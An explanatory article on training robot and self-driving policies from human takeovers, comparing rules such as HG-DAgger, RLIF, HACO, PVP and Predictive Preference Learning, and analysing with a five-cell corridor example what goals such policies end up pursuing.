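# What a policy trained only on human takeovers can be said to want

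## How a policy is trained from human takeovers

Learning from human takeovers is a way of training robots and driving programs. A person watches the machine work, takes the controls when it goes wrong, and hands them back once the trouble has passed. The machine then learns from the record of these takeovers. In the versions relevant here, nobody writes down a numerical measure of success for the machine to maximise. The data now come from ordinary roads as well as laboratories. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) updated a driving model with 11,162 takeovers by drivers and safety testers in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) taught household robots to box books and prepare breakfast bowls. Programs trained this way can be very competent, but it is harder to establish what goal they have, if any, because nobody wrote one down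 for them.

### Basic terms

A policy is the trained function that turns what the machine observes, its state, into an action. For a car, the state might be camera images and a speed, and the action a steering angle and a pedal position. Some policies return a single action, while others return a probability π(a|s) for each action a in state s.

The conventional way to train a policy without showing it what to do is reinforcement learning. An engineer writes a reward function, which assigns a number r to each state and action, and a learning program looks for the policy that collects the largest long-run sum:

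r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so a reward counts for less the later it arrives. The value Q(s,a) is the sum the machine can expect if it takes action a in state s and carries on from there. Given accurate values for the best way of carrying on, choosing well is easy: take the action with the highest Q. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe a standard way to learn these values, called Q-learning. After each step from s to a next state s′, the program adjusts its estimate:

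Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a new one that combines the reward just received with the best value available in the next state. Over many steps, value spreads back from the rewarded state to the states that lead to it. Some systems trained on takeovers keep this update rule but remove r and add scores derived from takeovers.

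Behavioural cloning uses no rewards. Engineers record a person doing the task and adjust the policy to make the person's actions more probable, by minimising the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded state-action pairs. Researchers applied it to lane keeping as early as the 1980s. The recordings include the driver's actions but not the reasons for them.

### One training session

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot from scratch, each within 15 minutes. Their program repeats the same cycle every 0.2 seconds:

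1. The sensors deliver the state, and the policy proposes an action.
2. The program checks whether the supervisor, the person watching, has taken the controls.
3. If she has not, the robot executes the policy's action. If she has, it executes hers.
4. The program stores the state, the policy's proposal, the supervisor's action if there was one, a flag for the takeover, and the next state.
5. The program draws a batch of stored steps and adjusts the policy.

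Other systems retrain at different times. Ai and colleagues retrain between rounds of 25 attempts, and Ren and colleagues retrain from the logs long after the drive. How a person takes over also varies. In the *HG-DAgger* test car (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the supervisor turned the steering wheel to take control and pressed a button to return it. The household robots have touch sensors in the operator's grips, so the operator returns control by letting go. Systems can also differ in when the operator should let go. In *Res-HIL* (2026), the operator releases the controls as soon as the machine can recover by itself.

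During such a session the machine's behaviour is a mixture of two sources. Write h(a|s) for the probability that the supervisor would choose action a, and let I(s) be 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The probability b that the machine actually performs a is then

b(a|s) = (1 − I(s)) π(a|s) + I(s) h(a|s)

*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) lets the switch, I, depend on both the state and the proposed action, which suits a supervisor who reacts to what the machine is about to do. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) replaces this yes-or-no switch with a takeover rule, which gives the probability that the supervisor takes over for each state and action. A real person's takeover rule also depends on the machine's behaviour over the last few moments, because people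 need time to react.

The human and the machine reached the recorded states together. When training ends and the machine runs alone, I is 0 everywhere, so the formula's second term is zero and whatever part of the good behaviour came from the supervisor is lost.

A session yields four signals:

- the timing of the takeover, which is the step where the flag changes from 0 to 1;
- the overridden action, which the policy was about to perform at that step;
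- the correction, meaning what the supervisor does until she hands back;
- silence, meaning the steps at which she could have taken over and did not.

Some set-ups yield fewer than four signals. Pronovost and colleagues study supervisors who have only an emergency stop, which marks a behaviour as unacceptable without showing a better one. All four signals are also less reliable than the list suggests. Many systems keep logging the policy's proposals during a takeover, and some of those "overridden" actions may match what the supervisor is doing. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people tended to take over when the robot stalled, and their corrections were often suboptimal. Peng and colleagues treat silence as a sign that the machine is behaving as the human prefers, and they assume the supervisor pays attention throughout. But even an attentive supervisor can react late. If a driver grabs the wheel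 a second after the car began to drift, the record shows a second of silence during a mistake. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the six seconds before a takeover as suspect, and Ai and colleagues give the fifteen frames before one their own label.

### Why engineers train this way

Rewards are hard to write because an engineer has to reduce everything a passenger wants, such as arriving soon, not crashing and not being thrown about, to one number per moment. A learning program may then find a way to score well without doing what the engineer intended. Peng and colleagues tried adding the driving simulators' own reward functions to their takeover method. Success fell from 86 to 76 percent of drives in one simulator and from 73 to 47 percent in another. Each variant with a reward ran only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the rewards brought no visible benefit.

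Trial and error is also less practical on a physical machine than in a game. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that real attempts use up equipment and human effort, and that a failure can leave a robot in a position from which it cannot continue. In the first of those simulators, a standard reinforcement learning program crashed about 1,740 times over a million training steps, against about 77 crashes over 40,000 steps with takeovers. The crash rates per step are nearly the same, so there were fewer crashes with takeovers because training could stop much sooner.

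Behavioural cloning from fixed recordings avoids both problems but is prone to drift. A good driver's recordings rarely show the car half out of its lane, so once the cloned policy makes a small error, it enters states it has hardly seen, does worse there, and moves further from the recordings. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that, in the worst case, a policy that errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of 1 percent and 100 steps, that bound allows a mistake at every step, compared with an average of one mistake in total if errors did not compound.

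Their remedy was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner drives, the expert labels each state it reaches with the action she would have taken, and the program adds these pairs to the data and retrains on everything collected so far. The bound on how much worse the learner performs than the expert then grows in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover from any single wrong action with little loss of performance. If one wrong action can ruin the whole task, the advantage can disappear. In the early rounds, the program may use a weighted coin toss at each step to choose between the expert's action and the learner's.

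People are poor at supplying labels while the learner drives. Kelly and colleagues explain that they get no feedback from their own steering, and that random switching of control between human and learner feels like a lag in the controls, so people overcorrect. HG-DAgger, the human-gated version, lets the supervisor decide when to take over and keeps her in sole control until she hands back. Only her actions during takeovers enter the data. In their simulated driving task, the resulting policies improved faster and more steadily than those from DAgger or cloning, measured by collisions and road departures. Peng, Mo and colleagues found an advantage over cloning in only one of two simulators, where HG-DAgger had a 47 percent success rate and cloning had 20 percent. In the other, both methods stayed below 8 percent.

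Later systems tried to get more out of each takeover. *UniIntervene++* (2026) lists several. Sirius weights recorded steps by the trust that takeovers reveal, RLIF penalizes the policy when a takeover begins, and HIL-SERL uses both corrections and demonstrations in reinforcement learning. The clearest recent evidence for collecting data where the policy fails comes from Ai and colleagues. They started with policies that averaged 25.6 percent success across eight tasks and added either 100 more demonstrations or 100 attempts with corrections. Demonstrations raised average success to 58.3 percent, and corrections raised it to 93.9 percent. On a fridge-opening task, the extra demonstrations lowered success from 39.6 to 30.4 percent.

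Road data are messier, because drivers take over late or for no good reason. Ren and colleagues tested their model in reconstructions of real traffic scenes. Training it to copy the recorded driving directly raised its success rate from 70.87 to 75.30 percent. Moving the corrections earlier and replacing doubtful examples raised it to 81.60 percent.

### What "only" covers

These policies are "trained only on takeovers" in the sense that takeovers are the only human judgement used during training. There is no reward function, and nobody scores the results for the learner. But most of the systems also use data from steps that the machine took unsupervised, and many start with a policy that could already do part of the task.

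| System | Starting point | Machine's own steps in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues, driving | policy cloned from 10,000 human actions | dropped |
| Peng and colleagues, simulated driving | untrained | kept |
| Peng and colleagues, mobile robots | untrained | kept |
| Ai and colleagues, household robots | demonstrations, in some cases a large pretrained model | dropped in the main version |
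| Pronovost and colleagues, emergency stops | an earlier policy, often a cloned one | kept |
| Ren and colleagues, production cars | model trained on expert driving | kept |

No system in the table learned only from takeovers. Where engineers discard the machine's own steps, they train on demonstrations as well, and the two systems that start untrained rely heavily on the machine's own steps. When Peng, Mo and colleagues removed those steps in one simulator, success fell from 73 to 33 percent, again in a single run. The steps contain no human action, but they show which state follows which action and that the supervisor chose not to intervene. So if a finished policy heads steadily for some outcome, the takeovers may not be the cause, since the policy may have learned to do this from demonstrations before the first takeover.

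### A robot in a corridor

In a small example that can be worked through by hand, a robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. Cell 0 is the top of a flight of stairs, and cell 4 holds a charging dock. The robot starts in cell 2, and the episode ends when it reaches the dock. In each cell it can go left, stay or go right. The supervisor takes over only when the robot is about to step left from cell 1.

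What she does next comes in two versions. In the short takeover she moves the robot one cell to the right and hands back. In the long takeover she drives it all the way to the dock. Suppose that the untrained policy begins by going left twice:

| Step | Cell | Policy proposes | Short takeover | Long takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | left | silence; robot moves to 1 | silence; robot moves to 1 |
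| 2 | 1 | left | supervisor moves it right, to 2 | supervisor moves it right, to 2 |
| 3 | 2 | any action | policy back in control | supervisor moves it right, to 3 |
| 4 | depends on step 3 | any action | policy in control | supervisor moves it right, to 4; episode ends |

The first step took the robot away from the dock and towards the stairs, and the supervisor did not intervene. The robot never enters cell 0, so the record contains nothing about what happens there. In the long version, who controls the robot in cell 2 depends on how it got there, with the policy in control at step 1 and the supervisor at step 3. The takeover rule determines when she steps in, but a separate rule must determine when she hands back control.

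An engineer with a reward function might instead give a reward of 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for everything else, with γ at 0.9. In cell 2, going right is then worth 0.9, staying put for one step 0.81, and going left 0.73, provided that the robot goes straight to the dock afterwards. Anyone could point to the reward and say that she had trained the robot to dock. The takeover record contains no rewards, so the question of what the robot wants remains open, even though the supervisor wanted it docked.

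According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its behaviour. On this view, the robot wants to dock if assuming that it does predicts its movements better than any other assumption. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward function from observed behaviour, and on this approach the robot's goal is the reward that its choices would maximise. On the mimicry account, the policy reproduces what the supervisor would do in each cell and has no further goal of its own.

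## What each training rule makes of a takeover

To train a policy from the record of a session, an engineer has to choose a rule that turns the four signals into a quantity for the learning program to minimise or maximise. A program can learn different behaviour from the same record under different rules. Five rules come up repeatedly in this field, either as methods or as baselines that newer methods try to beat.

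| Rule | Timing | Overridden action | Correction | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | selects which steps to store | no role | example to copy | no role |
| RLIF | reward of −1 on the step before | no role | ordinary experience, reward 0 | reward 0 |
| HACO | cost at the first step of the takeover | lower score | higher score | passes scores backwards |
| Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) | selects which steps to label | score of −1 | score of +1 | passes scores backwards |
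| Predictive Preference Learning | selects which actions to compare | worse half of a comparison | better half, and an example to copy | no role |

The HACO, PVP and Predictive Preference Learning papers call their methods reward-free, meaning that the program never sees a task reward, such as a point for arriving. A reward-free method can still give the program something to maximise. RLIF, HACO and PVP build a long-run score out of takeovers and train the policy to make that score as high as possible. HG-DAgger and Predictive Preference Learning build no such score and adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

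### Copying the corrections

HG-DAgger applies behavioural cloning to the initial demonstrations and the corrections. Its loss, meaning the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is the usual one for cloning:

L(π) = average of −log π(a_h|s) over the stored steps

Here a_h is the supervisor's action in state s.

Kelly and colleagues model the supervisor as having a set of safe states in mind. She takes over when the car leaves that set and hands back control when it returns. The timing of her takeovers therefore determines which data the policy trains on, but has no other effect on it. The loss has no term for the overridden action, so the policy learns that a person steered left at this point, but not that the car was about to drive straight into an obstacle. In their model, the supervisor also sees the full state of the world, while the policy gets only sensor readings. If she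 brakes for something the sensors miss, the policy has to copy an action whose cause it cannot detect.

The rule trains the policy to act as the supervisor does along her demonstrations and on the way back to them. In the corridor, the short takeover adds one example, going right in cell 1. The long takeover also adds going right in cells 2 and 3. After the short takeover, the robot's behaviour in cell 2 depends on any earlier demonstrations and on how the policy generalises, because the new example doesn't cover that cell.

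In the 2018 road test, a real car drove among simulated obstacles in five fixed layouts. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that so little driving has limited statistical weight. They also used the timing of takeovers outside the loss, to set a risk threshold. Their policy consisted of several neural networks, and the program logged how much the networks disagreed each time the driver took over. The threshold was the average of the later entries. In simulation, the finished policy collided about 12 times as often when it started from states above the threshold as from states below it.

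Engineers still use the rule. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), a large pretrained model for tabletop robots, adds HG-DAgger corrections to its training examples and weights all the examples equally.

This approach works less well when takeovers come late. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) give the example of a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the supervisor steps in just before the crash, the policy learns to avoid hitting the tree but may not learn to stay on the path. In their simulations, policies learned less from delayed takeovers than from prompt ones.

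### Penalising the takeover

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same weakness by training the policy on the fact that the human took over. People can often spot a mistake that they could not correct well. A driver who takes over and slams on the brakes just before a collision has demonstrated poor driving, but the fact that she had to step in is still informative.

If the supervisor takes over at step t, the program gives step t−1 a reward of −1. Every other step gets 0. An ordinary reinforcement learning program then maximises the long-run sum, which is

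−(γ^t₁ + γ^t₂ + …)

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the steps that provoke takeovers. The best possible total is 0, and any policy earns it if nobody ever takes over. With γ at 0.9, a takeover ten steps away costs only 0.35. RLIF therefore pushes the policy to make takeovers rare and, where it cannot avoid one, to put it off.

Corrections enter the data as ordinary experience. The program can learn from them which states follow from which actions, but the policy gets no reward for acting like the supervisor. The overridden action has no reward of its own either, because it never took place. In the corridor, the −1 is assigned to the move from cell 2 to cell 1, which the supervisor allowed, rather than to the move left from cell 1, which she stopped.

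Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on a simulated two-legged walker, with scores scaled so that 100 matches a reference expert. In the simulated supervisor, an expert policy supplied the corrections and a separate value function determined when to take over. When the value function gave the expert's action a clearly higher value than the walker's, the supervisor stepped in about 95 percent of the time. With an expert that scored only about 20, RLIF reached 103 and HG-DAgger reached 12.

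The walker's skill must have come largely from the timing of the takeovers. When they came at random, RLIF with the same expert averaged only 19, and the results varied widely between runs. The value function contained far more information about walking than the expert did, and the timing of the takeovers conveyed that information to the walker. The walker didn't get it in the HG-DAgger runs, because the supervisor stepped in based on the difference between the walker's action and the weak expert's. RLIF's advantage disappeared with an excellent expert, which scored about 110. RLIF then reached 109, while a version of HG-DAgger with very frequent random takeovers reached 113.

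A person, like the walker's supervisor, can judge a movement that she could not perform. Luo and colleagues also had a human operator supervise a real robot arm. After about 20 minutes, the arm had learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in every trial. It also learned to unfold a cloth in 95 percent of trials.

Later evidence from real supervisors is less favourable. In *Q-OIL*, four people supervised six methods on two simulated object-handling tasks. HG-DAgger made some progress, but RLIF failed to learn within the limits of 8,000 and 12,000 steps. *Q-OIL* also tested how well simulated supervisors predict real takeovers. When a supervisor that reacts to the quality of a single action, as in the walker test, predicted a takeover, it was right 11 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for random guessing and 18 percent for a model that reacts to stalled progress.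 The choice of simulated supervisor also changed which learning method performed best. The walker result is therefore a poor guide to what a policy will learn from a typical person's timing, though it does show what a policy can learn from well-informed timing.

RLIF also depends on penalizing the right step. *ROVE* (2026), which presents a reinforcement learning method for humanoid robots, tested this on a whiteboard-erasing task. Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover cut success from 65 to 50 percent. Operators spend the first moments of a takeover adapting to the robot, and the earlier penalty made the program treat those movements as part of the recovery.

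Zhu and colleagues attribute a takeover to a recent stretch of behaviour rather than a single step. They suppose that the supervisor adds up the errors she has seen in that stretch and takes over when the total exceeds her tolerance, α. The errors in a stretch that ended in a takeover must then total more than α, while those in a stretch without one, under the same or a lower tolerance, must total no more than α. The program compares many such pairs and learns a penalty for each action that gives the takeover stretches higher totals. To find α, the experimenter asks the supervisor afterwards how late she was. The policy then minimises the learned penalty while copying the corrections. In simulated driving and humanoid control, this reduced crashes without worse performance on the task. Unlike HG-DAgger, the method learns from stretches without a takeover. It can also trace a takeover to an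 action well before it, which RLIF cannot do.

### Scoring the supervisor's actions

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, combine three aims in a rule called HACO. The policy maximises

Q(s,a) + entropy − Q_int(s,a)

Q is a proxy value, a learned score for actions built from takeovers instead of from a reward function. At each takeover step, the program lowers Q for the policy's overridden action, a_n, and raises it for the supervisor's action, a_h, by minimising the difference

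Q(s,a_n) − Q(s,a_h)

The program then spreads these scores back to earlier steps with a version of Q-learning that has no reward term.

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions. Including it in the total encourages the car to try different manoeuvres wherever the supervisor tolerates them.

Q_int is the expected long-run cost of takeovers. A takeover has a cost only at its first step, and the cost depends on the angle between the two actions:

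C = 1 − cos(angle between a_n and a_h)

Suppose an action consists of a steering value and a pedal value. If the car was about to accelerate straight ahead and the supervisor brakes in a straight line, the two actions point in opposite directions and the penalty is 2. If she also accelerates straight ahead, the penalty is 0. Unlike a fixed penalty, this rule avoids penalizing the policy when the supervisor takes over late and the car is already doing the right thing.

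The takeover cost is essential to HACO, because without it the trained car drove straight for the edge of the road. With all three terms, the car reached its destination in 83 percent of drives through 50 simulated scenes it had not trained on, compared with 4 percent for HG-DAgger. Training took 30,000 steps, and the human drove for about 8,300 of them. The trained cars drove slowly and often yielded at intersections. Li and colleagues attribute this caution to the supervisor, who usually rescued the car by slowing it down, a pattern that spread to its ordinary driving.

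All three inventors of HACO also worked on PVP, which is simpler. Peng, Mo and colleagues dropped the entropy term and the takeover cost, and gave the scores fixed targets. The program minimises the sum of two losses:

- label loss = average of (Q(s,a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s,a_n) + 1)² over the takeover steps
- spreading loss = average of (Q(s,a) − γ max Q(s′,a′))² over all steps

PVP's label loss pulls the score of the supervisor's action towards +1 and the score of the overridden action towards −1. Its spreading loss is again Q-learning without a reward, and the policy takes the highest-scoring action. The fixed targets matter because in HACO the difference between the two scores can grow without limit. When Peng, Mo and colleagues put a HACO-style loss into PVP in one driving simulator, the success rate fell from 73 to 27 percent.

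Giving the supervisor's actions a reward of +1 and the overridden ones −1 creates a problem for Q-learning, which needs the state that follows each action. An overridden action never takes place, so the record does not include the state that would have followed it. With only the +1 rewards, a policy can increase its reward by provoking takeovers.

Although the PVP paper interprets the supervisor's silence as approval, the method gives no positive label to steps where she stays silent. Those steps get their scores entirely from what follows them. A silent step scores well if it leads towards a situation where she once demonstrated something and badly if it leads away, even if she was content to watch.

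PVP's main test used the same driving simulator as HACO's, again with 50 unseen maps. After 40,000 steps, of which a person drove about 14,600, PVP's success rate was 0.857. HG-DAgger reached 0.045, and plain cloning from 30,000 demonstrated steps reached 0.073. Adding the simulator's own reward did not help. Without the spreading loss, PVP's success rate was 0.220, so most of its advantage depends on passing scores from the labelled steps to the others.

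These figures need some caution because Peng, Mo and colleagues report the best saved version of each policy and ran most of the competing takeover methods only once. HACO reached 0.83 in its inventors' own test but 0.139 in this one. The supervisor now used a keyboard instead of a steering wheel, but such a large drop suggests that these results depend heavily on the person and the set-up. The gap between PVP and HG-DAgger is harder to dismiss, because HG-DAgger did equally badly in both tests. That gap was smaller in the second simulator, at 26 percentage points.

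Later versions keep the basic mechanism. For their mobile robots, Peng and colleagues added HG-DAgger's cloning loss to PVP, so the policy is trained both to choose actions with high scores and to copy the corrections. In simulation, this version needed fewer takeovers than the original. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes a driving method that also spreads proxy values without a reward, but learns a probability distribution for each score instead of a single number.

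### PVP in the corridor

The corridor example illustrates what a policy trained this way ends up pursuing. The calculation is constructed, not taken from an experiment. It assumes that the program keeps a separate score for each move, holds the labels fixed at +1 and −1, and uses a discount factor of 0.9. It also assumes that the robot has tried every unlabelled move in cells 1 to 3 at least once, without any objection from the supervisor.

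After the short takeover, the program has two labels, both in cell 1: +1 for going right and −1 for going left. Every other move scores 0.9 times the best score available in the cell where it ends.

1. Going left from cell 2 leads to cell 1, where the best score is 1. The move scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
2. Staying in cell 2 leaves the robot where the best score is 0.9. The move scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
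3. Entering the dock from cell 3 ends the episode. There is no reward and no further move, so this scores 0.
4. The best move in cell 3 is therefore to go back left, which scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
5. Going right from cell 2 leads to cell 3, so it scores 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73.

| Cell | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0 |

The robot goes left from cell 2 and right from cell 1, so it moves back and forth between them forever. If someone places it in cell 3, next to the dock, it moves away from the dock and joins the same loop. A reward for docking would produce the same scores in cell 2, but with left and right swapped.

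After the long takeover, the supervisor has gone right in cells 1, 2 and 3, so going right scores 1 in each. No other move can score more than 0.9, so the robot goes right every time and docks.

The supervisor wanted the same thing in both cases. She took over at the same moment and for the same reason, and the only difference was when she let go. PVP's best score in a cell depends on how many steps the robot needs before it can next make a move the supervisor has demonstrated, with each step of delay multiplying the score by 0.9. After the long takeover, the demonstrated moves happen to lead to the dock. After the short one, the only demonstrated move is beside the stairs, and the robot keeps returning to it.

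The robot still paces when the labels are not held fixed. In the real method, the spreading loss also acts on the move labelled +1. If both losses have equal weight, the score for going right from cell 1 settles at 0.84 instead of 1, and the other positive scores shrink in proportion.

The long takeover is more fragile because the robot docks only if the policy's proposals differ from the supervisor's moves. PVP logs those proposals throughout a takeover and labels them −1. If the policy had proposed going right in cell 3, where the supervisor also went right, that move would have received both +1 and −1. Its score would settle at 0, and the robot would turn back one step from the dock.

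*Q-OIL* reports a similar failure in a test on a 20-by-20 grid. Its method has a task reward and adds a bonus to the steps that the supervisor controls. When a single value function learned from both, the bonus spread back to the states before the takeovers, where the robot had been failing. The trained robot got stuck on the way to its goal. The researchers stopped the spread by learning a second value function from the task reward alone and using it to look ahead. A method without a task reward cannot learn this second value function.

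PVP's success in driving is compatible with the corridor result. Peng, Mo and colleagues advised participants to drive the first one or two episodes entirely by themselves, and people controlled 37 percent of all steps in the main test. The record therefore probably contained +1 labels along whole routes, as after the long takeover. Real supervisors would probably also step in if a robot paced back and forth, and each new correction would add labels closer to the dock. A supervisor who only nudged the robot briefly away from danger would provide much less information about where to go.

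### Comparing actions in predicted states

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses a prediction of where the machine is heading instead of proxy values. When the policy proposes an action, a simple motion model calculates the states the machine would pass through if it repeated that action for ten steps, or one second of driving. The supervisor sees the predicted path on a screen and takes over if it leads to trouble.

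The program then assumes that her correction would be better than the overridden action in the current state and also in the first L predicted states. For each of these states, s̃, it adds a comparison between the two actions and minimises

L_pref = average of −log σ(β log π(a_h|s̃) − β log π(a_n|s̃))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. β, which Cai and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in probability. If the policy assigns both actions the same probability, a comparison contributes about 0.69 to the loss. The contribution shrinks as the correction becomes more likely relative to the overridden action. The program adds HG-DAgger's cloning loss for the states in which the supervisor acted.

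This rule trains the policy to copy her and to avoid the rejected action in places it would have reached without her. In the corridor, the predicted result of going left from cell 1 is cell 0, the top of the stairs, so the policy would learn to prefer right over left there, even though the robot has never been there. The loss does not include silent steps.

The weak point is the assumption that one correction suits several future states. A sharp turn that avoids an obstacle now may be wrong four steps later. Larger values of L cover more of the dangerous states but make the comparisons less reliable. In the driving tests, success peaked at L = 4 and then declined.

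Cai and colleagues compared the rules with real people in the same simulator that the HACO and PVP tests had used, but with a budget of only 10,000 steps:

| Rule | Steps driven by the human | Success on unseen maps |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive Preference Learning | 2,900 | 0.76 |
| PVP | 4,900 | 0.46 |
| HACO | 6,300 | 0.11 |

PVP's earlier score of 0.857 took four times as many steps, so the lower score does not contradict it. The display of predicted paths explains at most part of Predictive Preference Learning's advantage, because the method also did better in a separate comparison where a trained program acted as the supervisor and used the same takeover rule for every method. There, Predictive Preference Learning reached 0.80 after 6,000 steps, and PVP reached 0.56 after 10,000. Predictive Preference Learning also beat PVP on two simulated robot-arm tasks, wiping a table (0.80 against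 0.58) and fitting a metal ring over a peg (0.51 against 0.35). Cai and colleagues have not tested the method on a physical robot.

In further tests with the simulated supervisor, the full method had a success rate of 0.81, compared with 0.42 for the cloning loss alone and 0.04 for the comparisons alone. Success fell to 0.36, lower than with ordinary cloning, when the program copied the correction in the predicted states without comparing it with the overridden action. It was 0.38 when a random action replaced the overridden one. The overridden action, which HG-DAgger discards, therefore carried much of the useful information. The method did not need silent steps here, probably because the motion model already predicted where an action leads, which PVP has to learn from those steps.

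## Which aims the takeovers leave undecided

A robot can stop provoking takeovers without doing what its supervisor wanted. In the corridor, the supervisor steps in only when the robot is about to go left from cell 1. Suppose that a policy assigns one fixed move to each of cells 1, 2 and 3. There are 27 such policies, and 24 of them never provoke a takeover. From the starting cell, they produce six different behaviours:

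| Moves | What the robot does | Docks? |
|---|---|---|
| right from 2, right from 3 | goes straight to the dock | yes |
| right from 2, stay in 3 | waits next to the dock | no |
| right from 2, left from 3 | paces between cells 2 and 3 | no |
| stay in 2 | never moves | no |
| left from 2, right from 1 | paces between cells 2 and 1 | no |
| left from 2, stay in 1 | waits next to the stairs | no |

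The supervisor wanted the robot docked, but the timing of her takeovers does not distinguish docking from the other five behaviours. PVP learned two policies in the corridor, one pacing and one docking, and both are in the table. They differed because PVP also learned from what the supervisor did after she took over.

Pronovost and colleagues work out, for the general case, how much training leaves undecided when it only makes takeovers rare, and what then determines the robot's behaviour.

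### The policies that minimise takeovers

Their analysis describes a policy by what it spends its time doing. The visitation distribution d(s,a) is the share of time that the robot spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less:

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) × [P₀(s,a) + γP₁(s,a) + γ²P₂(s,a) + …]

Here P_t(s,a) is the probability that the robot is in state s and takes action a at step t. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. When γ is 0.9, the robot that never moves has a share of 1 for staying in cell 2. The robot that paces between cells 2 and 1 has a share of 0.53 for going left from cell 2 and 0.47 for going right from cell 1.

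Let φ(s,a) be the probability of a takeover under the supervisor's takeover rule. The takeover rate of a policy is then

sum of d(s,a) × φ(s,a) over all states and actions

The policies with the lowest takeover rate form a simple geometric shape, for the following reasons:

1. Take any two visitation distributions that the robot can produce. If policies can randomise freely, some policy also produces any weighted average of the two. The set of possible distributions therefore has no holes or dents.
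2. With a finite number of states and actions, this set is a polytope, a solid with flat sides like a cut gem, but usually with far more than three dimensions. Each corner belongs to a policy that always makes the same move in the same state.
3. The takeover rate is a weighted sum of the shares, and the weights φ are fixed. All distributions with the same takeover rate therefore lie on one flat plane, and lowering the rate slides the plane through the solid.
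4. At the lowest possible rate, the plane touches the solid at a single corner, along an edge or across a whole side. Each of these is a face of the polytope, and every policy on the face is equally good at avoiding takeovers.

In the corridor, the six behaviours in the table are the corners of this face. The rest of the face consists of mixtures of these behaviours, such as tossing a coin in cell 2 to decide whether to stay or go right.

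The size of the face depends on which actions the supervisor stops. If every state has a single best action and she stops every departure from it, the face shrinks to one corner, the best policy. If she stops only one bad action in one state, as in the corridor, the face contains many policies.

An action can also be ruled out because it leads to a situation where a takeover is unavoidable. A supervisor might not object to a car speeding on a straight, icy road. But if a car at that speed cannot get round the next bend without a takeover, no takeover-free policy includes speeding on the straight. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, if some policy avoids takeovers entirely, the face contains exactly the policies that use only the remaining actions.

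The geometry is idealised in two ways. A neural network cannot represent every possible mixture of behaviours, so the set of distributions it can produce may not be convex. The takeover rule also leaves out the robot's recent behaviour, which affects when real supervisors take over.

### How informative a supervisor is

A large face does no harm if all the policies on it do the job equally well. Pronovost and colleagues therefore measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true reward between any two policies on the face:

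largest value of the sum of [d(s,a) − d′(s,a)] × r*(s,a), for d and d′ on the face

The true reward, r*, represents what the supervisor wants. The supervisor is informative if any policy that avoids takeovers does nearly as well under r* as the best such policy.

In the corridor, if the true reward is 1 for docking, going straight to the dock earns a discounted sum of 0.9 and the other five behaviours earn 0. These are the highest and lowest sums any policy could earn. Avoiding takeovers therefore does not guarantee that the robot will dock, although it does keep the robot off the stairs.

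An engineer cannot calculate this measure for a real system without knowing the true reward, r*, and if she knew r*, she could train on it directly. The measure is useful in simulations, where the experimenter knows r* and hides it from the learning program.

### What chooses among the remaining policies

Training always ends with one particular policy, so something has to select it from the face. In practice, this is usually an extra term in the training objective. RLIF, which penalises takeovers, normally comes with an entropy bonus that encourages varied actions. Pronovost and colleagues propose an alternative called Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), which pulls the policy towards the one that the robot had before takeover training began. RIFT minimises

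takeover rate + ω × average of KL(π, π₀)

The starting policy is π₀, and ω sets the strength of the pull. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's action probabilities in a state have moved from the old ones:

KL(π, π₀) = sum over actions of π(a|s) × [log π(a|s) − log π₀(a|s)]

It is 0 when the two policies are identical. The average covers the states that the new policy visits.

The theorem describes what happens as ω shrinks towards zero, so that avoiding takeovers takes priority and the pull only breaks ties. All the policies on the face have the same takeover rate, which leaves only the KL term to minimise. The first part of that term is the negative of the policy's entropy. Minimising the whole term is therefore the same as maximising

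average of log π₀(a|s) + entropy

This is the standard objective of reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, with log π₀(a|s) as the reward. Within the permitted behaviour, the robot acts as if its reward for an action were the logarithm of the probability its old policy gave that action. An action the old policy chose 80 percent of the time has a reward of −0.22, and one it chose 10 percent of the time has a reward of −2.30. With an entropy bonus alone, the log π₀ term is missing, and the robot acts as if its reward were zero everywhere.

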